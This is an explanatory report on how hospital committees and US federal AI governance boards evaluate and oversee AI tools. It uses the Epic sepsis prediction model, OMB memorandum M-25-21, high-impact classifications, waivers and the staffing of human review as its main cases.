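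An alert may not help a sepsis patient even when staff respond to it, because the doctor may already know about the sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that only 183 of the sepsis patients the model identified had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find one such case. A committee should ask for this number, because it is a better guide to an alert's value than the share of all sepsis patients it flags.

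Michigan's committee would also have had to decide what counted as sepsis. The model did much worse in the study than Epic had reported, but one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The doctors on a committee should settle the definition before testing, because the vendor and the hospital may otherwise get different results that are each correct under their own definition.

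In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives two possible reasons. The new disease may have made the model less accurate, or there may have been too few staff to handle the alerts, accurate or not. In either case, nurses could no longer tolerate an alert threshold that had been acceptable in 2019.

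Another hospital team's first sepsis alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped paying attention. For the next one, the team set two targets before choosing a threshold. It aimed to catch 80% of septic patients and to flag about 7.2% of the others. No threshold comfortably met both targets. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports that the team chose one that produced fewer false alarms than the target allowed but caught 76% of septic patients. The team deliberately accepted the four-point shortfall so that staff would keep paying attention to the alerts.

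### What has changed since 2021

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. To compare the four health systems, they found the score at which each would catch 60% of sepsis patients. The last row of the table combines two of their figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
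|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| False alarms per sepsis patient flagged | about 7 | about 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Sepsis patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis patients flagged in advance | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Michigan would have missed far more patients if it had used Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory would have had many more alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14. A setting recommended by a vendor or used by a neighbouring hospital is therefore only a starting point for testing.

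The patients left out of the test developed sepsis within an hour of assessment, before the hospital had the result of a blood count that the model needs. Epic advises against relying on scores from that first hour. The researchers had good reason to exclude these patients when they measured the model's accuracy, but a committee is responsible for all patients. With the excluded patients counted, the model would have warned of 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan instead of 60%. Faster blood tests might help more than another change to the threshold.

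The new version beat the old one at all four sites, at every threshold and on every measure. When both caught 60% of sepsis patients, the old version produced roughly 6 to 13 false alarms for each true one, and the new version roughly 3 to 7. The new version's warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. The researchers found no age, sex, racial or ethnic group for which it did disproportionately badly. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

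These ratios count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the burden is much heavier if every high score sets off an alarm. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the new version at a threshold of 25 and found about six false alarms for each true one when counting by patient, but about 24 when counting every score. The researchers thought the higher ratio would probably be unsustainable on a ward. A committee should ask which ratio a vendor is quoting. It can also have the software stay silent for eight hours after each alarm, which reduces the number of alarms but doesn't make any single alarm more likely to be right.

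By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations still used the old one. Some may have had practical reasons to keep it, but on the evidence from these four health systems, the old version is a dominated option. A hospital that approved it in 2018 and set no review date could easily still be running it.

### Smaller and different hospitals

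Hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, who cite a 2025 *Health Affairs* article on how American hospitals evaluate predictive models. Small hospitals have the most excuse, because they may have no data scientist and the vendor's model may already be in the records software they bought.

Research from large teaching hospitals can't supply the missing evidence, because their patients are different. A study of Epic's first model in nine hospitals found that it did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the researchers suggested such models might be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. The second version also did better at the two health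 systems that included community or safety-net hospitals than at the two large referral centres. A small hospital could therefore benefit more from the alert than Michigan did.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes a test of the model's first version in two county emergency departments. The model caught too few sepsis patients to be useful, and on some measures it did no better than random alerts.

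A small hospital also has too few cases for a precise test. If it sees 50 sepsis patients during a silent trial and the model flags 30, its best estimate of the share the model catches is 60%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Several small hospitals with similar patients could pool their results and share an analyst. Each would still have to choose its own threshold, because a ward with two nurses at night can't answer as many alarms as one with six. The committee can do this without a data scientist, by asking a nurse to estimate how many extra checks a shift can absorb and then finding the threshold score that produces that number.

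### Federal AI governance boards

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and is also a federal agency, so it has to follow the government's rules on AI. GovExec (2026) reports that the department accounted for 215 of the 445 uses that agencies classed as "high-impact" in the 2025 inventory of federal AI, including software that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres.

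OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, gave the largest agencies 90 days to convene an AI governance board, though they could use an existing body. The agency's deputy head chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. Members must represent the offices responsible for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Other offices, such as procurement and customer experience, join when relevant.

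The Department of Veterans Affairs already had such a body, the AI Governance Council, under an earlier memorandum. The deputy secretary chaired it, and the chief AI officer and the health service's chief digital health officer were vice-chairs (Department of Veterans Affairs, 2025). Other members came from the offices that run benefits, cemeteries, staffing and purchasing.

The board's members have a good range of official knowledge, but they don't include a veteran who depends on the benefits unless one happens to work in those offices. The memorandum tells boards to consult outside experts "as needed and appropriate", and recommends hearings, surveys and user tests to consult the public.

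The boards also have less power over individual systems than their membership suggests. The memorandum has them coordinate and govern AI in general, but assigns decisions about particular uses to other people.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a use on OMB's list is really high-impact | An agency official, who must tell the chief AI officer in writing; the chief AI officer can overrule a "no" |
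| Whether a small pilot can go ahead without all the safeguards | The chief AI officer |
| Whether to waive a safeguard | The chief AI officer, who can't delegate the decision and must certify the waiver every year |
| Whether to accept the risk of a use | A trained official at the "lowest appropriate level" |

This arrangement is fast, and the official who accepts the risk probably knows the programme well. But nobody has to bring a disputed case to the board, where the lawyer and the civil rights office would hear about it. An agency could fix this by requiring in its own rules that every waiver and every decision to exempt a use on OMB's list go to the board.

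### What counts as high-impact

A high-impact use of AI must have seven safeguards, including testing before launch, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that doesn't provide them must get a waiver or stop using the system, so most of the argument is about whether a use counts as high-impact.

The "high-impact" label applies when the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people. OMB lists 15 categories of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis and crime prediction. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that in 2025 agencies decided 110 uses in those categories were not high-impact. Many said that the AI was not the principal basis for the decision.

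Brookings also compared the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 uses had lost their high-risk label and eight had gained one. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, including machine learning that sorts threats at FBI field offices.

Some of these changes are sensible. The Energy Department removed the label from Microsoft's Copilot office assistant at one laboratory, and few people would consider that tool a danger to anyone's rights. Others are harder to defend. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis for a decision, because most systems inform a person who then decides. She thinks it is much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Her test would include more trivial uses, but an agency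 could review those quickly.

OMB's list includes pre-employment screening, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). In the experiment with 181 recruiters, those with the more accurate assistant seemed to put in less effort. If busy officials do the same, an AI ranking that officially only supports their judgement may become the main basis for it. The agency could check this by tracking how often officials depart from the ranking.

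The Small Business Administration had a similar dispute but no board to settle it. In September 2026, its inspector general found that the agency had never convened its governance board, more than a year after the deadline. The agency was paying the software company Palantir at the time to help detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered this a high-impact use. Managers disagreed, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). OMB's list supports the inspector general's view, since it includes detecting the fraudulent use of government services. The agency has accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including finishing the board's charter.

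### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards for their high-impact AI uses or stop those uses. Brookings found that the agencies' 2025 inventories lacked some of the required safeguard information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation. An agency may have safeguards that it left out of its inventory, but nobody outside the agency can check a safeguard that it hasn't described.

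Some agencies caught up. Veterans Affairs filled in all nine fields for each of its 90 high-impact uses in operation, such as software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. It withdrew four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The Environmental Protection Agency was still working on its one high-impact system, and NASA had not finished the independent review of its own. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an update nor replied to questions, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them from their biometric data.

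Almost no agency used a waiver. The Energy Department's chief AI officer issued one of the few, waiving the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department classed the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

Agencies may have issued few waivers because they are meeting the requirements, or because an official who wants to avoid a safeguard can instead decide that the use isn't high-impact. That decision removes all seven safeguards at once and, unlike a waiver, needs no annual certificate. Because there are 110 such decisions and hardly any waivers, anyone judging these bodies would do better to start with the decisions. Agencies must publish summaries of them, as they do for waivers.

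### Human review without enough humans

Hospitals and agencies can add human review to a system they didn't build more easily than any other mitigation, but they need the staff to do it. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026). OMB still requires suitable human oversight of every high-impact use and timely human review for people who appeal.

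Before relying on human review, a board can check whether the agency has enough staff to do it. Suppose a benefits system flags 2,000 claims a week and a careful review takes 15 minutes. That is 500 hours of work a week, enough for 12 to 13 full-time staff. Five reviewers would have only six minutes per claim and would probably approve most of what the system suggests. The board could raise the threshold until the system flags about 800 claims a week, which five people can review properly, and have someone check a sample of the unflagged claims for missed cases. If the board considers the missed cases unacceptable, it has to find more reviewers or stop using the system.
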